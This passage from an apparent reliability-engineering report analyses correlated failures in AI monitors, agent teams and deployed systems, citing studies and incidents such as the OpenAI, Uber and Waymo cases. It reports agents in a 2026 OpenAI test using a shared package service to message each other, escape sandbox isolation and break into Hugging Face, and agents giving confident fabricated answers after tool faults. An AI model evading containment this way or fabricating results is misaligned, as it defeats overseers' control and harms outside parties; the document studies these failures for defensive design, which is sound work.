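An analyst cannot put the 60% from the Helm questions into a fault tree, because it measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. If a monitor can only allow or block an action, its only possible error on a destructive change is to allow it, so two monitors that are both wrong always agree. The analyst needs the correlation between whether one monitor is right and whether the other is.

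*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports how strongly errors correlated between AI agents on a set of 50 questions, using models from four families. The average correlation was 0.68 for two agents using the same model and 0.40 for two using different models. By the study's calculation, ten agents with a correlation of 0.40 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters.

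If two monitors each miss a fraction m of destructive changes, and their misses have correlation ρ, then

P(both miss) = m² + ρm(1 − m)

With m = 0.01 and ρ = 0.40, this is 0.0001 + 0.00396, or about 0.4%. The next table shows the results if the company in the database example adds a second monitor with the same miss rate and the permission service still fails independently.

| Relationship between the two monitors | Both miss | Destructive changes per million tasks |
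|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.01% | 0.001 |
| Different models, correlation 0.40 | 0.4% | 0.04 |
| Same model, correlation 0.68 | 0.7% | 0.07 |
| Identical decisions | 1% | 0.1 |

In this calculation, the second monitor reduces the risk by about 60% if it uses a different model and by about 30% if it uses the same one. If the two monitors failed independently, the reduction would be 99%.

The weak step is applying a correlation from those questions to monitors that are wrong only 1% of the time. A single agent in the study was wrong on about 30% of questions, and at that error rate a correlation of 0.40 means that both agents are wrong together about 1.9 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. If the company applied that ratio instead of the correlation, it would estimate that both monitors miss the same 0.019% of destructive changes, about a twentieth of the figure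 in the table. The study gives no reason to prefer either method.

Correlations can also fail to transfer at all. The agent proposes a destructive change in 1 task in 1,000 and the monitor misses 1 in 100. Because these probabilities differ so much, the correlation between the two events cannot exceed about 0.31. A correlation of 0.40 would mean that both events happen together more often than the agent proposes a destructive change, which is impossible.

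Each test question also arrives alone and has a known answer, whereas a deployed monitor may have to find one harmful step in hours of harmless activity, using logs and labels that the agent helped to produce. The tests leave out these shared logs and labels, so failures could be more strongly coupled in deployment. They could also be more weakly coupled, because the questions test what a model knows, and recognising a destructive command may require very little of that knowledge.

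Few published studies directly measure when monitors miss the same problems. One exception, *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (2026), concludes that a panel's performance depends more on the skill of its individual monitors than on whether they come from different model families. This fits the older warning against pairing a strong method with a weak one merely because they differ.

A company could start by testing its own monitors on 1,000 planted destructive changes. Two monitors that each miss 1% of the changes would probably have no misses in common if they failed independently, but about four if their misses had a correlation of 0.40. Four shared misses would be strong evidence against independence but too few to estimate the correlation precisely.

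## Experiments on errors spreading between AI agents and tools

Two monitors can miss the same destructive change without exchanging a message. When agents pass work to one another, one agent can also build on another's mistake. In the database example, suppose one agent checks which databases are in use and writes in the shared notes that the orders database is a test copy. A second agent reads the notes and proposes clearing out the test copies. The monitor reads the same notes and approves the proposal. The second agent and the monitor have both reasoned correctly from a false premise, and unlike an overload, this error doesn't slow anything down.

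Tools can also supply false premises. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) gives the example of a service that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent then reports as all of them. In *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, Vinay (2025) describes shared memory that disappears or gets overwritten mid-task, leaving agents with different versions of the facts, but doesn't measure how often this happens. Sometimes each result is correct but the combination is wrong, so checking the results separately would miss the error. In *Dittany*, Sun, Shao and colleagues (2026) describe a travel planner that combines $2,880 of lodging with $720 of transport, exceeding its $3,000 budget.

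### Ten steps in a row

If a job takes ten steps, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the steps are independent, the whole job succeeds with probability

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904

or about 90%. A missed error in the first step changes the outlook for that particular run. Someone who saw the first step finish without an alarm would give the other nine a 91% chance of success, but all nine can work properly and still deliver a wrong result. The overall 90% doesn't change, because it already counts that run as a failure.

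The estimate goes wrong when an analyst also gives later steps credit for catching earlier mistakes. In the next table, a step that catches a mistake also corrects it.

| What later steps do about an earlier error | An error in step 1 survives | Jobs that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Never catch it | Always | 90.4% |
| All catch it or all miss it, with equal probability | 1 time in 2 | 94.6% |
| Each has a separate 50% chance of catching it | 1 time in 512 | 98.0% |

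In the last two rows, each later step has the same 50% chance of catching an error, but the failure rate is 5.4% in one and 2.0% in the other. If the later steps all rely on the same notes, the middle row is probably closer to the truth.

### One wrong notice in six agent teams

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted a false statement in teams of three or four language-model agents and followed it from message to message. They put the statement, a plausible but outdated notice about moving a data source, in the first agent's standing instructions. They built the teams with six popular software frameworks and gave the agents roles such as architect, engineer and reviewer. At each step they measured the share of agents whose output repeated or relied on the notice, leaving out any that rejected it.

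| Arrangement | Frameworks | How the notice spread | Average share of agents that adopted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, where work passes forward | MetaGPT, LangChain | One agent at a time | 100%, 89% |
| Star, with a coordinator in the middle | LangGraph, CrewAI | In a jump, once the coordinator adopted it | 100%, 100% |
| Mesh, where everyone reads everything | AutoGen, CAMEL | To almost everyone within three steps | 100%, 100% |

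The reviewers did not reliably stop the notice. In the star-shaped teams, a notice that began with the coordinator reached every agent, while one that began with a worker reached only 16% of agents in CrewAI and 10% in LangGraph, because it had to get past the coordinator first. The coordinator is therefore a shared resource that can block an error or pass it to everyone.

Xie and colleagues also modelled the spread. If each colleague who has adopted an error passes it on with probability β in a given round, an agent with k such colleagues adopts it with probability

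1 − (1 − β)ᵏ

In a five-agent mesh, the estimated probability that one agent persuades another, β, was 0.37. At that rate, four colleagues would persuade an agent 84% of the time. The formula treats their four messages as independent attempts, although all four may repeat one original mistake. The estimate of β also comes from a test with a meaningless codeword, so it measures how readily agents copy text and may not apply to claims they could check.

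The near-total spread in the main experiment probably overstates how far an ordinary mistake would spread, because agents are supposed to follow their standing instructions. When Xie and colleagues instead inserted a false claim as a plain message, it rarely reached the final output, except with one combination of framework and task, where it did so in 47% of runs. They tested their countermeasure only against deliberate attacks, so its success rate is weak evidence of how well it would work against accidental errors.

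They also argue that errors become harder to correct with time. When they intervened at step 2, a team had produced about 1 round of contaminated work, compared with 3.9 rounds when they waited until step 6. This increase is almost bound to happen because work accumulates, and the measure does not show whether a late correction succeeds.

### Second routes and shared inputs

A reviewer who sees only the wrong material has little to check it against, so sending the evidence by a second route may help more. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) disturbed the messages between agents in a study of more than 29,000 runs across 100 tasks, which included using a shopping site and fixing software. Messages went missing or arrived late, outdated, incomplete or altered, as can happen in ordinary networks and programs.

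The first arrangement was a chain in which a worker agent's evidence passed through a verifier to the agent that made the decision. In the second, a supervisor delegated the work and checked the evidence. The third was the chain with a direct line added from the worker to the deciding agent. With faults present, the chain succeeded in 3.3% of runs, the supervised team in 3.2% and the team with the direct line in 53.0%.

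The experiment favoured the direct line because it always carried the evidence as it was before the fault. The researchers had therefore built in the independence that a real deployment would have to demonstrate. Some tasks required supporting evidence as well as a correct answer, so a few failures were correct answers without that evidence.

The direct line also helped only once there was evidence to send. It raised the success rate by about 66 percentage points when the worker's final message went missing, but by less than one point when the fault removed the original request or the data the worker needed. An agent could sometimes recover lost data by looking again. In one set of 110 runs with a lost observation, the agent later received similar data in 82, and 74 of those succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed.

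*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared an error in one agent's input with the same error in the input that all the agents shared. The experiments used six arrangements of agents, including voting and debate, and questions that required facts from several Wikipedia articles. An error at one agent reduced accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average, depending on the model, and an error in the shared input reduced it by 16 to 27. Part of the difference arose because more agents received the shared error, which is also why a shared input is dangerous. The largest of the three models was the most accurate before errors were added, yet its teams lost 21 to 33 points.

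Sharing one step can nearly double the chance that two teams both fail. If two independent teams each do the ten-step job and someone can tell which answer is right, both teams fail in about 0.9% of cases. If they share only the first step, both fail in about 1.7%, because the 1% chance of an error in that step affects both.

For a fault tree, these experiments help estimate P(B | A), the probability that later work goes wrong once an error has occurred. They give no estimate of P(A), because the researchers inserted the errors themselves. The estimates of P(B | A) may also become outdated quickly. One of Yu and colleagues' models dates from 2024, and a mesh team built on it answered only 38% of questions correctly before the researchers added an error. The effect of how the agents are arranged may last longer. In Zhou and colleagues' study, switching to the team with the direct line rescued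 19% to 27% of failed runs, while switching to a different model rescued at most 4.5%.

### Faulty tools and attempts to contain the damage

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 multi-step tasks with real files and databases, then made the tools fail in nine different ways. Across 2,100 runs, the agents recovered correctly between 19% and 68% of the time. In 6% to 26% of runs they ended with a confident wrong answer, usually because they had accepted the faulty data when they first saw it and used it in later steps.

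A monitor that checked the agents' work against the recorded tool outputs and gave them feedback on what to correct raised the rate of correct recovery from 45.6% to 56.3%. It reduced confident wrong answers from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs, leaving about 62% of them. The monitor in the database example misses only 1% of destructive changes. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but an analyst would need good evidence before assuming that a monitor is that reliable.

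Warnings may achieve even less. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) studies services that report success but return a wrong number. Unprotected agents gave wrong answers 74.0% of the time, and warning them that the number had failed a consistency check reduced this only to 70.1%. Also allowing them to answer "cannot be determined" reduced it to 18.2% on average, with individual models ranging from 0% to 59%. Withholding the suspect number left 1.7% wrong, but agents then mostly gave no answer instead of finding the right one, so this works like a check that fails closed. *RITE* (2026), an evaluation of agents for online commerce, likewise found it easier to make agents look for errors than to make them repair those they found.

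Sun and colleagues tested software that repairs agents' work during the run. It lists what each step should produce, checks the results before later steps use them, and then repeats a step or adds missing work. For the travel planner, it would keep the route and transport and search for cheaper lodging. Across 9,000 tasks in 30 applications, accuracy rose from 58.0% to 84.8%, while the amount of text the models processed rose by about 18%. Language models also help to write and apply the checks, so the software may miss some of the same errors as the agents.

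### Finding the failed run and the failed step

An agent can also fail by stopping before the job is done and sending a polite, fluent reply. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studies monitors meant to detect such runs and identify the decisive step, when failure became unavoidable. Its main test uses simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, where a program checks the final state of the database to determine whether the agent succeeded.

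On three sets of failed runs, a rule that always named the last step, without reading anything, was correct 67%, 88% and 96% of the time, and no tested method did better. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed runs to look for an action after which the goal was out of reach, and found one in only 66 (11%). In the rest, the agent had given up. By convention, the benchmark labels the point where it gave up, which is usually near the end, so the last-step rule scored well. For failures with a verified decisive step, the rule was little better than guessing.

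An analyst who wants to enter "the step that went wrong" as a basic event may therefore find that no such step exists. This depends on the agent and the task. In a newer telecom test, 87% of failures had a verifiable decisive step. Some published methods also identify the step more accurately than fixed rules do. On one set of failed runs by agent teams, the best method identified the right step 52% of the time, compared with 16% for the best fixed rule.

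Yu and colleagues had more success at locating faults, but on an easier problem. They disabled a known agent in a team and compared the damaged run with a normal one. Picking the agent whose output changed most identified the disabled agent 43% of the time. Their method, which subtracts the damage passed on by earlier agents, identified it 77% of the time. When they used this method to choose which agent to restore, the team's accuracy rose from 17% to 31%, almost matching the undamaged team's 32%. A company investigating a real failure will seldom have a normal run of the same task for comparison.

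Simple patterns in a run can also help to detect failures. Naagarajan and Streif scored detectors by how often they ranked a failed run as more suspicious than a successful one, so guessing would score 0.5. Counting the steps scored 0.72, but run length was an unreliable guide. Failed runs tended to be longer in the airline test and slightly shorter in the shop test. Naagarajan and Streif's own monitor, which compares the model's internal activity with that of successful runs, scored 0.79, but only 0.62 on failures in which no tool had reported an error. A language model used as a judge labelled 99% of runs as failures and ranked them no better than chance.

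Even a fairly good detector produces mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Naagarajan and Streif set their detector to flag 10% of successful runs. If 5% of all runs fail, 25% of its alarms are correct, but if 1% fail, only 6% of its alarms are correct. Those figures imply that it catches about 63% of failures, so in 10,000 runs with 100 failures, it would flag about 63 failed runs and 990 successful ones.

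Sun and colleagues report that 88% of their system's alarms were correct in tests where about 42% of unaided runs failed. If the runs the system checked failed at the same rate, the same detector would be correct in only about 1 in 10 alarms when 1% of runs fail.

Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend using such a monitor to rank runs for human review. The ranking then determines which runs the reviewers see, so if they open only the 1,053 flagged runs, they also miss the 37 failures that the monitor missed.

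## Incidents in deployed AI systems

Researchers created the faults in the agent-team experiments, but couplings have also caused trouble in AI systems that companies were operating or testing. Four incidents between 2018 and 2026 are documented well enough to examine: two at OpenAI, one involving an Uber test car and one involving Waymo's robotaxis. In each case we can name a branch that a fault tree would have needed, but that doesn't show that anyone drew a tree and left the branch out. Neither OpenAI's write-up of its 2024 outage nor Waymo's post about its stalled cars mentions a fault tree.

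### OpenAI's outage of 11 December 2024

On the afternoon of 11 December 2024, all of OpenAI's services, including ChatGPT and the video generator Sora, failed or slowed badly for more than four hours. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* traces the outage to a new telemetry service that the company had introduced to help its engineers monitor their computing clusters better, as part of a push to improve reliability.

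OpenAI runs hundreds of these clusters, which are groups of computers managed by software called Kubernetes. Each has a control plane, which administers the machines, and a data plane, which does the work, such as running the models. OpenAI had designed the two to be largely independent, so that if a control plane failed, engineers couldn't change the cluster but the services already running there would carry on. However, those services used DNS to look up each other's network addresses, and DNS needed the control plane.

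The telemetry service made every machine in a cluster send requests to the control plane, and each request took more work to answer in a larger cluster. If that work grows in proportion to the number of machines, the total load grows with the square of that number. A hypothetical cluster of 2,000 machines would then put 400 times as much load on its control plane as a cluster of 100, so a test on a small cluster may reveal very little about a large one. OpenAI had tried the service on a test cluster the day before and seen no problems. It had also checked how much processing power and memory the service would use on every cluster, but not how much load it would put on the control plane.

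| Time (Pacific) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:23 PM | Engineers approve the change, which starts an automatic rollout |
| 2:51–3:20 PM | The rollout reaches every cluster |
| 3:13 PM | Alerts notify engineers |
| 3:16 PM | Customers begin to notice problems, and engineers identify the cause |
| 3:27 PM | Engineers begin moving traffic away from the affected clusters |
| 3:40 PM | The effect on customers is at its worst |
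| 4:36 PM | The first cluster recovers |
| 7:38 PM | The last cluster recovers |

The damage was slow to appear because each machine cached recent addresses. Services could still find each other after the control planes failed, until the cached addresses expired over the next 20 minutes. Monitoring for the rollout focused too much on the health of the services, which still looked normal, and too little on the health of the clusters, so the rollout continued until it had reached every cluster. When the caches were empty, the services all needed fresh addresses at the same time, which put even more load on the control planes.

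Engineers identified the cause within minutes. To fix it, they had to remove the telemetry service through the control planes, which were too overloaded to respond. They tried shrinking the clusters, blocking new administrative requests, and adding control plane capacity, all in parallel. The first cluster recovered 80 minutes after they identified the cause. Some others remained impaired because many services were trying to download what they needed at the same time.

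*Quick takes on the recent OpenAI public incident write-up*, a post on the software reliability blog Surfing Complexity, identifies DNS as the unexpected link between the two planes. It also notes that Facebook's engineers had similar trouble in 2021, when an outage disabled many of the tools they would have used to repair it.

A fault tree based on the intended design would have put the cluster failures under an AND gate, since traffic can move from a failed cluster to a healthy one. With hundreds of clusters, the calculated chance of losing most of the large ones together would have been practically zero. The tree needed a single basic event that could affect every cluster, a harmful change delivered by the rollout. Within each cluster, it also needed a branch tracing failure from the control plane through DNS to the running services.

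The repair time would have been wrong too. Engineers needed 262 minutes to reverse the bad change after identifying the cause. If an analyst had assumed 15 minutes, the estimate of expected downtime from such events would have been about 17 times too low, even if their frequency was correct.

The outage was a loss of service, and OpenAI reported no harmful action by a model. A similar outage could be dangerous at a company that runs its monitors on the failed clusters and its agents elsewhere, if the agents can keep acting without monitoring. OpenAI said it would introduce changes more gradually, make running services less dependent on the control planes, and give engineers emergency access to those control planes.

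### The shared package service at OpenAI, May to July 2026

In 2026 a shared service at OpenAI undermined both containment and reliability. The company ran training and cybersecurity tests in sandboxes it meant to isolate from one another and, for many tasks, from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the sandboxes shared a service for installing software packages, and agents used it to exchange messages and reach the internet. One team saw signs of both in late May. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff let the test continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the package service caused an outage. Engineers repaired it and tests resumed before the people leading the response understood what the agents' messages meant for containment.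 Agents later broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A fault tree would have needed one event in which the package service defeats every sandbox's isolation, and another in which a repair restores the service but not the isolation.

### The Uber test car in Tempe, March 2018

The companies involved in the Uber crash had recognised a coupling in advance and dealt with it by removing a safeguard. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber was using to test its automated driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Volvo had equipped the car with collision warning and automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but both were off at the time.

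Volvo let Uber set up the car so that Volvo's safety features switched off during automated driving but worked normally when a person was driving. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, gives the two reasons that Uber and Volvo offered. Uber had added radars that operated on the same frequencies as Volvo's, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals. The car also had a single brake module, which Volvo had not designed to decide which command to obey if both systems tried to brake.

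The two systems shared radio frequencies and an actuator. Switching one off prevented any conflict but left only Uber's own braking and the person in the driver's seat to stop the car. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not replaced the full capabilities of the features it had disabled.

Uber's system could brake at up to 7 m/s², or 0.71 g, although police tests found that the car could manage about 0.92 g on that road. When the system detected an emergency, it waited one second before braking. This gave it time to rule out a false alarm and gave the operator time to take over. If its maximum braking could no longer prevent the crash after that second, it didn't brake hard to reduce the impact. Instead it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a supporting document from the same investigation, gives the timing of the system's actions:

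| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification keeps changing, and each change discards the record of her earlier movement |
| 1.2 | The system recognises an emergency and begins its one-second wait |
| 0.2 | The wait ends, and the alert sounds |
| 0.02 | The operator takes hold of the steering wheel |

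The operator had been looking down for about five of the last six seconds. She was streaming a video on her phone, and had spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking toward where she kept it. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react.

The operator was another check on the automated system, but her attention was not independent of it. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at noticing an automated system's failures when those failures are rare. If Uber had halved its system's dangerous errors but its operators had become twice as likely to miss each one, the risk would have stayed the same. A fault tree with a fixed probability for operator error would have shown the risk falling by half.

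An analyst working from Volvo's specifications would also have given the car credit for emergency braking that wasn't available, because turning on the automated system turned it off. If that braking fails to prevent 1 crash in 10 (an invented figure), a fault tree for ordinary driving would multiply the other probabilities by 0.1. With automated driving on, the correct multiplier was 1, so leaving out a branch for the disabled braking would have made the calculated risk ten times too low.

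Volvo simulated what its system would have done in 20 versions of the woman's walk across the road. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. This doesn't mean the system had an 85% chance of avoiding the crash, because Volvo chose the versions and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. The company also had an interest in the result. However, Thatcham Research in the United Kingdom repeated the scenario on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

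The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, not the disabled braking, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. The crash is therefore strong evidence that the companies removed a useful layer of protection when they responded to a coupling, but weaker evidence that the woman would have survived if the braking had been on.

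Uber and Volvo later removed both conflicts. According to the NTSB, by the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had moved its radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command takes priority. Volvo's emergency braking then stayed on during automated driving. Uber also put a second person in each car, partly as another monitor. A second monitor probably helps, but both people would be watching the same mostly reliable system, so their attention could lapse at the same time.

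### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that this is right, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. Their requests for confirmation spiked, the staff fell behind, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion.

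Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new, and found that they worked in smaller outages. If only a few lights are out, the cars' requests are largely independent of each other, so a small staff can support a large fleet. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reports that about 70 workers are on duty at any time for the company's global fleet. That fleet had more than 2,500 cars, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

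Suppose each car needs a worker's attention 1% of the time, so that 2,500 cars keep 25 workers busy on average. If the cars need help independently, they will almost never need more than 70 workers at once. But if a power cut causes another 125 cars, or 5% of the fleet, to ask for help together, the company needs about 150 workers. The percentages are invented, but they show how a staffing level that looks very safe when requests are independent can be too low when they share a cause.

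The backlog may also have made itself harder to clear. Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford Law School, says some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff might have had to free certain cars first, which is difficult if they handle each car as a separate case. The surge also delayed answers on the hotline that emergency crews use to contact Waymo, according to the county transportation authority, SFCTA. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and that emergency personnel waited on hold for 53 minutes in at least one case.

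These delays mattered because a car was blocking a fire engine. At 5:46 PM the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive about it, according to Mass Transit's *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026). Waymo paused its service at 6 PM, and at 8:24 PM the chief executive told the mayor that the reported locations were clear. Because the company took its cars off the road, we can't tell whether the backlog would have outlasted the power cut, as it would in a metastable failure.

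Accounts differ on whether the cars could reach the remote staff. CBS News reports that the mobile network failed in the power cut and the cars lost contact with their base. Waymo's post mentions only the surge in requests. The two explanations need separate branches in the fault tree, because more staff or fewer requests would solve a surge in demand, but hiring more people would not help cars that had lost contact. Both may have happened, so a thorough tree would include both, with the power cut as their shared cause.

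Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection, but that regulators had required them to have one. If he is right, a rule intended to make the cars safer helped create the coupling.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. This fits Waymo's account, in which a car that stopped and asked for help was working as designed. A fault tree for a single car would therefore not capture the problem. The top event should be something like "stalled cars block a street", and the probability that remote staff fail to answer in time should depend on how many traffic lights are out.

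Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Cyprus Mail that the government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. A second team would help only if it could handle a citywide surge in requests and the cars could still reach it. Waymo chose to reduce requests by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they would cross dark intersections more decisively. This should reduce the staff's workload, but it makes the whole fleet depend on the accuracy of the same information.

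It also addresses only one shared cause. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Cars stuck in the same traffic jam can all run out of power, even if every traffic light is working.

### Why the incidents give no failure rate

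The four incidents show that such couplings occur in real AI systems, in data centres and on roads, but not how often, because a rate requires a count of opportunities as well as failures.

The Tempe crash comes closest to having both an event count and a trip count. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, according to the NTSB, so one might estimate a fatal crash rate of 1 in 50,000 trips. But with only one event, the usual 95% interval runs from about 1 in 2 million to 1 in 9,000. We are also looking at this route only because someone died there, which biases the estimate upward.

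Volvo's emergency braking was off whenever the cars drove themselves, but the cars rarely needed it. A safety record of tens of thousands of trips therefore could not show how the cars would perform without that protection. Even a perfect crash rate would not measure the coupling between self-driving and the loss of emergency braking.

Public information about the Waymo cars that stalled during the San Francisco power cut became more specific between December and March. Waymo's December post gave the number of dark traffic lights its cars had crossed but not the number of times they had stalled. In January a Waymo representative told a state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). In March city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600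 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to Wang's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026).

The ratio of 1,600 stoppages to 7,000 crossings, about 23%, isn't a failure rate, because one car could stop several times, and it could stop in traffic nowhere near a dark light.

Near misses are even harder to count. Waymo mentions smaller outages in which its procedure worked, but does not list them. The warnings at OpenAI in May and June 2026 became public after the agents broke into another company's systems. If the agents had only overloaded the package service, outsiders might never have heard of it, or might have taken it for a routine outage.

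Companies have less reason to report a coupling when a second check stopped the problem or an engineer noticed it in time. Published incidents therefore probably understate how often couplings occur and overstate how often they end in harm.

Companies also wrote most of the accounts. Some of their admissions are embarrassing enough to be believable. OpenAI acknowledged that its engineers had locked themselves out in 2024, and that some early signals in 2026 "could have triggered an earlier response", as quoted by Axios. But a company decides which causes to investigate and which numbers to publish. Even an honest account written three days after an incident can omit details such as the possible failure of the mobile network in San Francisco.

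The Tempe investigation is the most independent of the four, since the NTSB is a federal agency with no stake in the outcome, but its investigators still relied on Uber for a playback of the car's sensor data and on Volvo for the braking simulation. An Uber executive and a Volvo director also belonged to the group that examined the automation. Investigators often need such help because the people who built a system understand it best, but relying on it means that outsiders may have trouble finding a coupling that the company has overlooked.

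In at least three of the cases, people at the companies knew about the relevant link or had seen signs of it: Uber and Volvo had discussed the shared brake module, Waymo had designed the confirmation requests, and a team at OpenAI had seen agents misuse the package service. DNS depended on the control plane by OpenAI's design, although the company doesn't say whether the engineers who approved the telemetry service had thought about this. The incidents are therefore weak evidence that nobody could have foreseen these failures. But hindsight makes the missing branches look more obvious than they were, because the incidents reveal only the links that caused trouble. An engineer at OpenAI in early December 2024 would have had to pick out DNS from everything else that depended on the control plane.

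## Methods for finding couplings and trials of those methods

Incident reports show which couplings caused failures. Before an accident, an engineer has to find those couplings among many others that will never cause one. With some methods, the engineer works on paper, answering a fixed set of questions about every part. With others, the engineer breaks something in a running system and watches what else stops.

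### A table of parts and shared resources

The simplest method is to draw a table with a row for each part of the system and a column for each resource the parts rely on, such as a network, a login, settings, data, a base model or people. The engineer marks every cell where a part uses a resource. A resource with two or more marks is a possible coupling. The marks don't show how dangerous a coupling is, so the engineer also asks what each part would do if the resource were missing, slow or wrong.

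The next table does this for the database example, with a few invented details. The software that runs the agent's changes waits two seconds for the monitor's verdict and then goes ahead. The agent, the monitor and the permission service all check the same record of which databases are live.

| Fault in a shared resource | Agent | Monitor | Permission service | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login service is down | Keeps its open connection to the database | Lets changes through | Lets changes through | No check is working |
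| Network is slow | Its change runs after two seconds | Reaches the right verdict too late | Works normally | One check is lost |
| Record of live databases is outdated | Takes the live database for a test copy | Approves the deletion | Allows the deletion | All three act on the same error |
| Base model misreads some requests | Proposes the wrong change | May misread the request the same way | Unaffected, because it applies written rules | Agent and monitor fail together |

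When a record is outdated, every part still runs and does what its designers intended. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) give a similar example in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, in which a maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician accepts it. The resulting action is wrong, although no single component appears to have failed.

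Resources also depend on other resources. In OpenAI's 2024 outage, the running services used DNS, and DNS used the control plane. A first draft of a table for that system might have marked only DNS as using the control plane, so the services would have seemed not to depend on it. The engineer has to mark every service that uses DNS as using the control plane too. Repeating this step for all the resources in the table until no new marks appear reveals the indirect links.

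The work is tedious but manageable. The table for a deployment with 20 parts and 30 resources has 600 cells, and asking about a missing, slow and wrong resource in each cell makes at most 1,800 questions, most of them quick to answer. The answers should come from current settings and records of network traffic, since a design document may not match the system as built, as at Browns Ferry. The answers also go out of date. Pan and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts whenever a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow changes, and the table helps to identify those parts.

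Its main weakness is that someone has to think of each resource. Most engineers would list the login service, but a spreadsheet where one employee keeps a record of live databases is much easier to forget.

### The four-stage nuclear procedure

Nuclear engineers have a more formal version of this search. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedures for common-cause failure were partly a response to inconsistent practice. Of the eight entries in their list of earlier risk studies, two, for the Sizewell plant in Britain and the Oconee plant in South Carolina, left common-cause failure out of the model altogether. Both date from 1984, nine years after the Browns Ferry fire. The procedures have four stages:

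1. Learn how the system works, define the problem and draw the fault tree.
2. Identify groups of components that could fail from one cause, and screen out those that matter little.
3. Add common-cause events for the remaining groups, choose a model such as the beta factor, and estimate its parameters from past events.
4. Calculate the result, test how much it changes with the uncertain inputs, and write up the analysis.

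The IAEA, the international nuclear agency, includes a summary of this framework in its own guide.

Most of the searching happens in the second stage. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's second volume distinguishes functional, spatial and human couplings, which are the ways a cause can reach several components. In the database example, the shared login service is a functional coupling. A spatial coupling would exist if the monitor and the permission service ran in the same data centre, and a human one if the same team wrote the settings for both. Functional couplings can also link equipment with no direct connection, such as two machines that rely on one ventilation system. A software equivalent would be two programs competing for the same computer's memory.

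The volume also distinguishes a failed component from a "functionally unavailable" one, which could work but lacks something it needs. A login outage makes both checks functionally unavailable. An engineer who tested each check separately while the login service was working would find nothing wrong with either.

An analyst can still miss a coupling by grouping only similar components, which would leave the permission service out of the monitor's group. The same problem arises at reactors that have main and backup sets of diesel generators, which analysts usually treat as separate groups even though one manufacturer often supplied both. *Common-Cause Component Group Modeling Issues in Probabilistic Risk Assess* covers a related problem, components that belong to more than one group.

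Screening keeps the analysis to a reasonable size, but it needs a cautious starting assumption. If the analyst first gives every group a beta factor of 0.1, the calculated risk rises almost elevenfold for the monitor and the permission service, so that pair needs closer study. The same assumption doesn't change the calculated risk for two servers that email invoices, because losing both cannot let a destructive change through. The Reactor Safety Study's screening instead started by assuming independence.

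Analysts also need to find dependencies other than shared causes. In one set of 2,654 events at US plants from 1972 to 1981, the classifiers judged 422 to be dependent but only 113 to be common-cause events. About three quarters of the dependent events were of other kinds, such as one component's failure disabling another.

### Aviation's searches by place, event and design

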